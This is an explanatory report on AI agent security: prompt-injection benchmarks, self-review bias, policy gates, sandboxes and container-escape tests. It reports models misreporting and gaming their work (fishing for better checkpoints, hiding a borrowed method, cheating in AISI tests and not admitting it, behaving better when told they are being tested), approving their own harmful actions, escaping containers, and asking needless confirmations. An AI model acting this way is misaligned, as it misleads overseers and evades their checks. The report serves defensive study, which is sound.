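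On a selected set of challenges that both attempted, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. At least one participant beat each challenge, but a typical participant may not have beaten them all. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts aren't success rates, since they leave out failed attempts.

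The security company Gray Swan runs regular competitions of this kind and turns the results into a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Its partners in this work are government institutes in the UK and the US and several model developers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan removed duplicate entries and selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent could leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unwanted payment.

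Developers can compare models by turning a competition into a benchmark, but the attacks are then fixed. Models that were targets in the competition tend to do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models face attacks written mainly for other models.

### The arithmetic of repetition

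If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
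|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic gives the example of a hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the attacker would expect about one success. The formula only approximates the chance of at least one success here, because copies of the same email are not independent attempts.

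Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 9.5%. Rounding may explain the gap, because a single-attempt rate of 0.05–0.06% rounds to 0.1% and would produce 5–6% after 100 attempts.

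Another is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never in the other nineteen. The average is 0.1%, just as before. After 100 attempts the attacker has an 87% chance of success in the vulnerable scenario but none in the rest, so the average is only 4.3%. It could never exceed 5%, however long the attacker kept trying. Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts. A developer therefore can't work out from a single-attempt rate how often a persistent attacker will succeed, and has to measure repeated attempts directly.

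VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated software through a graphical interface. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than average. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

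### Rates for more recent models

Anthropic's September 2026 figures come from the Gray Swan benchmark. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

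The prediction for Fable 5.1 uses a more exact rate of 0.07%, from five successes in 7,124 runs. With so few successes, the true rate on attacks like these could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Most of the successes came when the model operated software through a graphical interface. The rate there after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. A company whose agents click through websites should plan with the 4.1% rate rather than the overall 1.0%.

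Among models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests under somewhat different conditions. It tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards. The blocking classifiers also sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but attacks succeeded about as often in those runs as in the rest, so this probably didn't distort the result much.

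The same model's rate can change when the test changes. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on this benchmark in July 2026. In September, its rate was 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The September tests also allowed requests to pass to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

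The September figures also don't measure adaptive attacks, because the benchmark's texts were written before the test. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. So the improvement extends to adaptive attacks, at least in coding, where the rates were already low.

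Anthropic's models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's April 2026 results, reports that without safeguards, attacks on a browser agent succeeded 80.4% of the time with Opus 4.6 and in one of 148 tests with Claude Mythos Preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, has also improved. *The Attacker Moves Second* predates all these models, so its attack success rates of over 90% may not apply to them.

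Resisting injection is also separate from refusing a user's harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But in tests without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### The case for imperfect defences

Those who use these methods generally don't claim they stop every attack. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic says protection at the model level will never be 100% effective. They argue that such defences are still worth having because they make attacks take more effort. Reducing an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of independent attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success from 69 to 693.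 If each attempt requires a new email, and failed attempts may alert someone, that could discourage many attackers.

Measurements with and without safeguards support part of this argument. In the browser tests from April 2026, safeguards reduced attacks' success rate against Opus 4.6 from 80.4% to 7.4%, and against the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 55.4% to 4.1%. They helped less in the test with 200 attempts through a graphical interface, where the rate fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two tests differed in more than the number of attempts, but the second is a reason not to assume that a large reduction will hold against a persistent attacker.

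Nasr and colleagues partly accept the argument. They consider detectors useful as one part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they object to treating a low score on a fixed test as proof of security.

The argument for input filters and trained resistance is strongest where no hard limit is available. For example, an assistant that answers customers' emails has to read text from strangers and reply to it. Its developer can restrict who receives the reply but cannot fully validate its contents. Anthropic says that developers must rely more on the model's own defences when they cannot limit its environment. It also prefers to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, despite the delay, because afterwards the log may show only a successful, authorised call.

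The number of attack attempts matters much less where a hard limit is available, such as keeping a password out of the agent's reach. A filter may still help by preventing wasted work and reducing the load on reviewers, but the developer doesn't have to depend on its miss rate.

### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack proves that a defence can fail under the conditions of the test, but a failed attack proves much less, because a different attack might succeed. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*" They want developers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences, and to make it easy for outsiders to try too.

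A test in which no attack succeeds leaves some uncertainty even about attacks of the same kind. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the true success rate were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, about one test in twenty of this size would produce no successes. Larger tests can reduce this uncertainty, but repeating familiar attacks cannot establish an upper limit on the success rate of unfamiliar ones.

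Scoring mistakes can also hide real failures or produce false ones, especially when a model does the scoring, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Most tests also end too soon to detect some attacks. An agent with long-term memory might save something from a hostile document and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark that covered attacks that build up across sessions. A model could have a very low attack success rate on every test described here and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

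## Experiments on agents that check their own work

Some hostile text gets past filters and misleads the model, and models also take harmful actions unprompted. Developers can guard against both with little effort by having the agent review its own work. For example, a coding agent may review its own pull request, or rate the risk of a command before the harness executes it.

How much such a review is worth depends on what the agent is judging. In the parser bug example, it might have to answer any of these questions:

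- Is the agent permitted to install the package? The answer lies in the organisation's rules and approvals.
- Is installing it risky? That depends on what the package is likely to do.
- Does the parser now work? That depends on how the code behaves when someone runs it.

Whether a package is permitted and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, so an agent can be right about one and wrong about the other. Researchers have tested all three kinds of judgement, though mostly in separate experiments.

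### The same action in two positions

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's rating of an action depends on the turn in which the action appears. They used three formats:

- In a fresh context, the action appears inside the user's message in a new conversation, and the user asks for a rating.
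- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own last turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Ratings run from 0 to 10. For each action, the measure of bias is

Δ = rating as the model's own action − rating in a fresh context

A model is lenient with itself if Δ is positive for correctness or negative for risk. Khullar and colleagues call this leniency self-attribution bias. They also varied the action's actual source, which greatly affected the results.

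They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly from 2025, on four main datasets.

| Dataset | Action | What the model rates |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch for a real software bug | Whether the patch is correct |
| Code risk | A patch that obeyed an instruction planted in the code | Security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| Computer use | A response to a scam email, pop-up or system notice | Risk |
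| Company email | Sending confidential documents to an outsider | Risk |

The bugs come from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. For the code-risk dataset, the researchers inserted unsafe requests that looked like notes from the project's maintainers, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. The computer-use dataset has 200 scenarios, and the actions in them were not produced by the tested models.

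### How large the bias is

The bias is easiest to measure for code correctness, because tests show which patches work. For randomly chosen pairs of one working and one broken patch, a judge in a fresh context rated the working patch higher about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format.

The bias raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. If a developer automatically merges any patch that the agent rates 8 or higher, a broken patch that would get a 6 in a fresh context may get an 8 and be merged. A working patch that would get a 9 in a fresh context gains little.

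In one code-risk setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky on average after the experimenters had forced them to click it.

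Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Position in the conversation and real authorship

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch usually had little effect on how it rated the patch. In a fresh context, they told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another. Ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn, even with no statement about who wrote it.

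In the coding tests, the strong bias needs both the patch's position in the judge's own turn and the judge having actually written the patch. When the researchers put another model's patch in that position, the bias usually shrank or vanished. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 still ranked 99% of pairs correctly when judging GPT-5's patches in these formats.

The results outside coding are less consistent. In the computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions. For essays that the models hadn't written, the main text of *Self-Attribution Bias* describes shifts in the model's own favour as more common, but a ranking in its appendix shows seven of the ten models becoming more critical on average. Nobody has yet explained what happens inside the models to cause these effects.

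Because this weakness depends on the model having actually produced the action, developers can miss it in testing. They usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of actions that other models or people produced. On such a test, asking the agent a follow-up question looks about as good as starting a fresh context, and it takes less computation because the software can reuse what it has already processed of the conversation. The weakness appears only after deployment, when the model starts judging actions it has just taken.

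These experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how the bias develops over hundreds of rounds of the agent loop. The fivefold increase in approvals applies only to cases in which the model had already followed the planted instruction, so it isn't an estimate of how often an agent approves bad code overall. The researchers also excluded computer-use cases in which the model either substituted a safer action or refused to accept that it had taken the harmful one.

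### Preference for one's own writing

In older studies of self-preference, a model chooses among several answers, one of which it wrote. The results are harder to interpret than a change in how a model rates the same action, because a strong model's own answer may really be the best.

Khullar and colleagues summarise the main findings on models' preference for their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. A model gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it, and its own text is predictable because the model generated it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour text written by other models in the same family.

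Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, so they could tell whether a model was right to prefer its own answer. Self-preference did disproportionate harm when the model was wrong. Tsui and colleagues studied correction and found that models fixed errors from an outside source but failed to fix identical errors in their own output.

Better models may not solve self-preference, the tendency of a model to favor its own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce it and can make it worse.

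### Asking a model what is permitted

Unlike questions of risk or quality, the question of whether an action is permitted usually has a definite, written answer. A developer could put the rule in the model's instructions and rely on the model to apply it. Jing tested this with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Jing gave each model the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had it rule on each of 150 commands five times.

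The models permitted 78.1% of clearly dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions). When commands reached a dangerous result by a less obvious route, 94.7% of attempts succeeded.

Models could allow a command, refuse it or ask for approval, and both figures use an unusual scoring rule that counts asking as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. But the instruction required models to ask, and if a person had been there to answer, asking would often have been the right response. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, so it scores 100% for dangerous operations permitted, although about a third of its decisions across all commands were requests for approval. The 78.1% is best read as the share of dangerous operations that would go ahead if agents granted their own requests. The share that the models approved outright is probably lower.

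The models were also inconsistent. Even with randomness set to its minimum, each model gave the same ruling all five times on only 49% to 71% of commands. Two models also requested confirmation for harmless commands, Claude Opus 5 in 28% of calls about them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63%. A person who receives that many needless requests may stop reading them.

The models in this test judged commands that someone else had written, so self-attribution bias cannot explain the failures. Models might do even worse when judging their own proposals.

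### Approvals tied to exact bytes

Jing's alternative puts the decision in ordinary program code. Following the old principle of separation of duties, it divides the work into four roles:

1. A planner proposes an action. It can submit command text, or a structured form with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments.
2. A policy gate applies 17 rules and answers allow, ask or deny. "Ask" means that a person must approve, and silence counts as a refusal.
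3. If the action involves a prepared file, the gate records a digest of it. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint.
4. An executor computes the fingerprint again just before running the file, and refuses if the two differ. It also marks the approval as used, so that it can't serve a second time.
5. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

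The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. Because of the structured form, the gate doesn't have to determine what command text would do, a step that disguised commands can cause it to get wrong.

Without the fingerprint, an approval covers only the description of an action, not the file that will run. An early version of the gate checked only the description, and in two of seven tests, a file that had changed after approval ran and deleted a decoy. After the correction, none of the seven ran. The same early versions let an agent reuse an old approval, much like the "always allow" button, which is risky by Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning.

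### The ladder of variants

Jing tested eight versions of the system on a benchmark of 313 cases to find out what each part contributes. The benchmark has 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. The main security measure is the share of disguised attacks that get through, counting only the 117 that could have executed.

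| Version | Attacks that got through | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no protection | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| The same, with the fingerprint check | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

Only the last two steps make any difference. The fingerprint check has no effect here because these attacks disguise a command rather than alter a file after approval. On the 31 attacks against the approval process, however, the check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

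The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. The gate has to recognise dangerous commands, which can be written in many ways. The sandbox blocks the forbidden change when the command runs, so it doesn't need to interpret the command. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the gate let through, so it missed 25% of them. Few studies of agents report enough to calculate this figure.

The full system also refused 6 of the 54 normal operations, a false-denial rate of 11.1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The sandbox caused all six refusals by blocking changes to a temporary folder where the gate permitted work. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries should prevent many of these refusals.

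### How far to trust these figures

Jing wrote a model of how the sandbox should behave and used it to predict the 7.7%, rather than running all 117 attacks in a real sandbox. The model also treated some harmless reads as writes, which put the false-denial rate at 20.4% until a review of each case lowered it to 11.1%.

A second test ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The close match with 7.7% is a coincidence, because none of the five commands that the model predicted would take effect was among the five that did. Of the five that did, three deleted files inside the agent's own working folder, one was a result contaminated by the agent's temporary files, and one deleted a decoy outside the permitted area without being refused. In the model, a sandbox that blocks writing in a place also blocks deleting there,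 but the real sandbox did not always do so.

A third test provides the strongest evidence for the sandbox. It ran the same commands with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs, the command was refused with the sandbox on and executed with it off, and the reverse never happened. The size of the effect will differ in other settings, but its direction is hard to doubt.

The comparison between prompts and the full design is weaker because the samples differ and each model ruled five times where the gate ruled once. For Claude Opus 5, 53 of 59 disguised attacks succeeded with only an instruction in the prompt, against 9 of 117 with the gate and sandbox. Sampling alone can't explain a gap this wide, but the ratio is not precise.

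One person designed the system, the attacks and the scoring, and ran everything on a single Windows computer. The benchmark was fixed before the tests began, which limits tuning in the system's favour but also means no attacker adapted to the gate. Outside replication would be more useful than a larger benchmark. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* reports a similar result, though it too comes from a company testing its own approach. Researchers told five models to cheat, and a fixed policy at the tool call cut successful cheating by roughly 79%.

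Jing's benchmark also exposed four programming errors that reviewing the design had missed, and two of them did not show up in the summary figures. One made part of the gate refuse every request, so the system merely looked strict. The other, the reusable approval, looked like one more passing case. The log also lost 31% of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once, until a correction made them take turns. A check outside the agent can be wrong too, and here only tests that executed the actions revealed it.

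### Reports of success

Agents can mislead people more easily about whether they succeeded than about whether they had permission, because they often choose what evidence to present. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked each to invent a better way to train a language model. They then compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

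Both models struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so scores vary even between identical runs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean. Reporting only the best run can therefore make a useless method appear to work.

The models' reasoning shows that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Fable 5 claimed an improvement where there was none. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training time. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour,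 but someone relying on the write-up would be misled in any of these cases.

Newer models also gave misleading accounts. GPT-6 Astra based its method on the published one and searched the code for that method's name, but did not mention it in the write-up. Much of what the models wrote was true, but they left out that the method was useless, borrowed or both, so a reviewer who only checked each statement could have passed the work.

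Self-review did not prevent a similar problem in an experiment led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. Its tools included software that simulated peer review. The agent reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature report. The researchers who wrote the papers gave its two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6.

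Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% against the standard the group applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round with newer models, in which no model met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference has little reason to keep revising its work and no reason to warn anyone about its flaws.

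An evaluation's result can depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what models can do, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts at cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. An evaluator who accepted the model's results without checking for cheating would have reported the larger figure, which METR considers far outside the range its tasks can measure.

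### How often agents cheat, and whether they admit it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in tests where a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat.

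Researchers then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they mentioned the action but presented it as allowed, possibly through a misunderstanding. Reading the models' written reasoning wasn't enough to detect cheating either, because they often took the action without reasoning about it. AISI instead uses a separate model to examine the full record of each run, and people review the records before AISI publishes capability results. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the separate model may miss some cheating.

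*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average on an unfinished benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, about three times as high.

A published rate may understate how often a model misbehaves at work, because the model may behave better when its prompt indicates a test. peralice also describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt the model to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the researchers added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

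The benchmark runs also show how an agent's account of its work can lead a person to doubt a correct independent check. The automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming these runs, peralice first concluded from the model's explanations that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference was material.

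### Where self-review helps

Self-review is still useful, and it works best when something other than the agent determines whether the work is correct. If an agent writes a program that doesn't compile, the compiler reports where the error is and the agent can try again. The agents in Kapoor's experiment ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, and they also caught some of their own fabrications. But they misjudged which hypotheses were worth pursuing and whether their conclusions meant anything, and no program could detect those mistakes.

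An outside signal is no longer independent, though, if the agent can influence it. The training scores in Epoch AI's experiment came from real runs, but the agent chose how many runs to make and which to report. A compiler's check is also narrow, since it may confirm that the program is valid but not that the agent had permission to write it or that the program does what the user wants.

A fresh context removes much of the bias when no such signal exists. Khullar and colleagues consider the failure in their experiments relatively easy to avoid by copying the record and the action into a new conversation. This may also help because the new conversation can leave out the planted text that misled the agent. It can't correct a belief the model would form again from the same material.

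Even a biased reviewer is useful if the system acts only on its objections. In Jing's rerun, the agent refused 5 of the 94 disguised commands before any other protection had to act. If an agent objects to its own action, the system can stop and ask a person, and the worst result is a false denial. The system can ignore the agent's approval and continue to the next check.

### What an independent check needs

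These experiments suggest four conditions, which are more specific than Sion and April's division into technical, managerial and incentive independence.

The checker should judge an action in a separate context from the conversation that produced it. Telling the checker that someone else wrote the patch is not a substitute, because such statements barely changed the ratings.

The checker should get the files, the test results and the full list of runs without going through the agent. A checker in a fresh context that receives only the agent's summary would have approved Fable 5's best training run. The evidence for an approval has to include the exact bytes that will run.

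The agent must not be able to approve its own requests, skip the check or decide what happens after a refusal. Jing's scoring rule shows that if an agent can approve its own requests, a model that always asks for permission is no safer than one that never asks.

The agent should not be able to edit the check on its work, including the rules, the tests, the log and the software that runs them. Someone also has to test that this limit holds, because in one place the sandbox in Jing's study prevented writing to files but not deleting them.

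A second copy of the same model can meet all four conditions if the harness starts it in a new conversation, gives it direct access to the evidence and enforces its verdict. It would then avoid most of the bias that comes from position. But because the copy has the same training, it is likely to share the first copy's misunderstandings, find its writing familiar and be misled by the same planted text. Another company's model would not find the writing familiar but may not find any more faults, as in Sion and April's experiment.

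Whether a copy of the agent's model is a good enough checker therefore depends on what it has to judge. Code should decide whether an action is permitted, rather than the copy or any other model, because code applies a written rule the same way every time. There may be no rule for deciding whether an action is too risky, so it is reasonable to have a copy review the action in a fresh context and to send its objections to a person. For checking whether a task succeeded, a copy is most useful when it runs code and looks for missing evidence. A copy that opens the parser pull request in a fresh context might well notice that a security test is missing, and a separate run of the original tests would reveal this even if the copy did not.

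## Tests of sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

In Jing's experiment, an operating-system sandbox stopped most of the commands that had been disguised to get past the policy gate and had succeeded. A sandbox may also have to contain an agent that is trying to escape, and how well it does so depends largely on what it shares with the host computer.

### Four kinds of isolation

Programs rely on the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and send data. Code that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel can often take over the whole computer, so the kinds of isolation differ mainly in how much of that kernel they expose.

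| Kind of isolation | What the agent's code shares with the host |
|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel and the file system, with some requests blocked |
| Container | The kernel, but with its own files and its own view of processes and the network |
| Container with a user-space kernel | A small part of the kernel, because a substitute handles most requests |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it up and imitates devices |

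A process sandbox, the lightest form of isolation covered here, runs an ordinary program on an ordinary system but blocks certain requests, such as writing files outside one folder. Wojtczuk (2013) pointed out that code in one common type of Windows sandbox could still use almost everything the operating system offers, so it could exploit almost any flaw in the kernel.

Containers, usually built with Docker, have the same weakness. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on an ordinary container as a strong boundary. It recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

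gVisor adds a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that stands in for the real kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself. An attacker then has to defeat the substitute before reaching much of the real one.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the hardware between virtual machines, and other programs imitate devices such as a disk or a network card. Each imitated device adds code that an agent can attack, so Firecracker, a hypervisor designed for security, provides very few. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* describes small virtual machines of this kind as the emerging boundary for agents, but adds that they still need network limits, monitoring and credentials stored outside them.

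### Network limits and credentials

An agent that can't escape can still send data out through any connection it has. Egress control usually blocks every outside address except those on a short list. A proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through, checks each destination against the list.

The proxy can also keep passwords away from the agent. Willison describes how a commercial product, Deno Sandbox, does this:

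1. The developer gives the secret to the system that runs the sandbox and names the host it is for.
2. Code inside the sandbox receives a meaningless placeholder instead.
3. The code sends a request to that host with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy, outside the sandbox, replaces the placeholder with the real secret and forwards the request.

Planted text can't get the agent to reveal the secret, because the agent never has it. But the agent can still use the secret while the sandbox is running, so if the secret allows deleting records, the agent can delete them. The secret's permissions have to be narrow too.

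An address on the list may also offer more functions than the agent needs. A permitted file-storage service, for example, may accept uploads to anyone's account, so the proxy must check whose account a request uses as well as where the request is going. After a leak through an approved domain, Anthropic began to treat each entry on its list as permission to use everything reachable there, rather than as a destination.

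### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic's post of May 2026 compares the isolation in three of its products. They run similar models but protect different people from different things.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's own servers. Nothing runs on the user's computer, and none of the user's folders are available inside the container. Files last for one session. This design protects Anthropic's infrastructure, and it protects customers from each other. If the agent took full control of the container, gVisor and the limits of the surrounding servers would still restrict it. However, the agent can't work on the user's own files or keep a lasting workspace.

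Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, which its process sandbox is meant to protect. The sandbox lets the agent read files, write only inside the project folder, and use the network only if someone permits it. The network rule matters a great deal because the agent may be able to read private files, and the rule keeps it from sending them elsewhere. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get this process to run a command without the sandbox, in which case the agent can escape without exploiting a kernel flaw.

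Claude Cowork does office work for people who may not be able to judge a command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Its first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, which mounted only the folder the user selected and a settings folder. Credentials stayed in the host's password store, and the machine received a limited, separately revocable token for each session. Software outside the machine's own kernel enforces two of the six main isolation mechanisms, so those two would still work if the agent gained full control inside the machine. The machine's kernel enforces the other four, so an agent that controlled it could switch them off.

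Even a perfect virtual machine doesn't protect the mounted folder. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option prevents the agent from deleting a file, but the agent can still ruin the file's contents by writing to it.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, because Cowork had been unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Willison recommends the same arrangement, which he calls an external sandbox, and in November 2026 he released three versions of it for coding agents. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the machine still limits whatever code the agent runs. This is convincing as long as the part outside has no other way to act on the host. But Cowork's locally installed tools can act on the host, because they now also run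 outside the machine, like any other software the user installs. Administrators therefore have to decide which tools to allow.

Anthropic reports that the standard components held up in all three products and that the weaknesses were in software it had built around them. A developer who chooses a strong hypervisor should therefore expect to spend most of the security review on the proxy, the mounts and the startup code.

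### Isolation against visibility

Companies often install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer for signs of an attack. When corporate customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the security software out, and it appeared on the host as a single opaque process.

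Anthropic now lets administrators export Cowork event logs after the fact, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An intruder inside the machine might have hours to act before anyone read the log.

Monitoring at the tool call recovers some of the lost visibility, because the harness can record or refuse each command before it enters the sandbox. Anthropic built a classifier that works at this point for its own model evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. But the harness has access only to the command. If the command starts a program that runs for an hour, tracking what the program does requires monitoring inside the sandbox.

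### Misconfigured and unpatched containers

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, measured how well models break out of containers. Each of their 18 tasks has a known weakness built into it, and a run works like this:

1. The researchers start a container inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that escapes is still confined.
2. They place a file containing a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container.
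3. The model gets a command line in the container and an instruction to escape. It isn't told what the weakness is.
4. The run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact string.

The easiest tasks reproduce common mistakes in setting up a container, such as giving it far more control over the host than it needs. The leading models reliably escaped in these tasks, each of which would take a security professional less than half an hour. Harder tasks require knowing about a particular flaw or completing several steps in a row. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty and never at the two highest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

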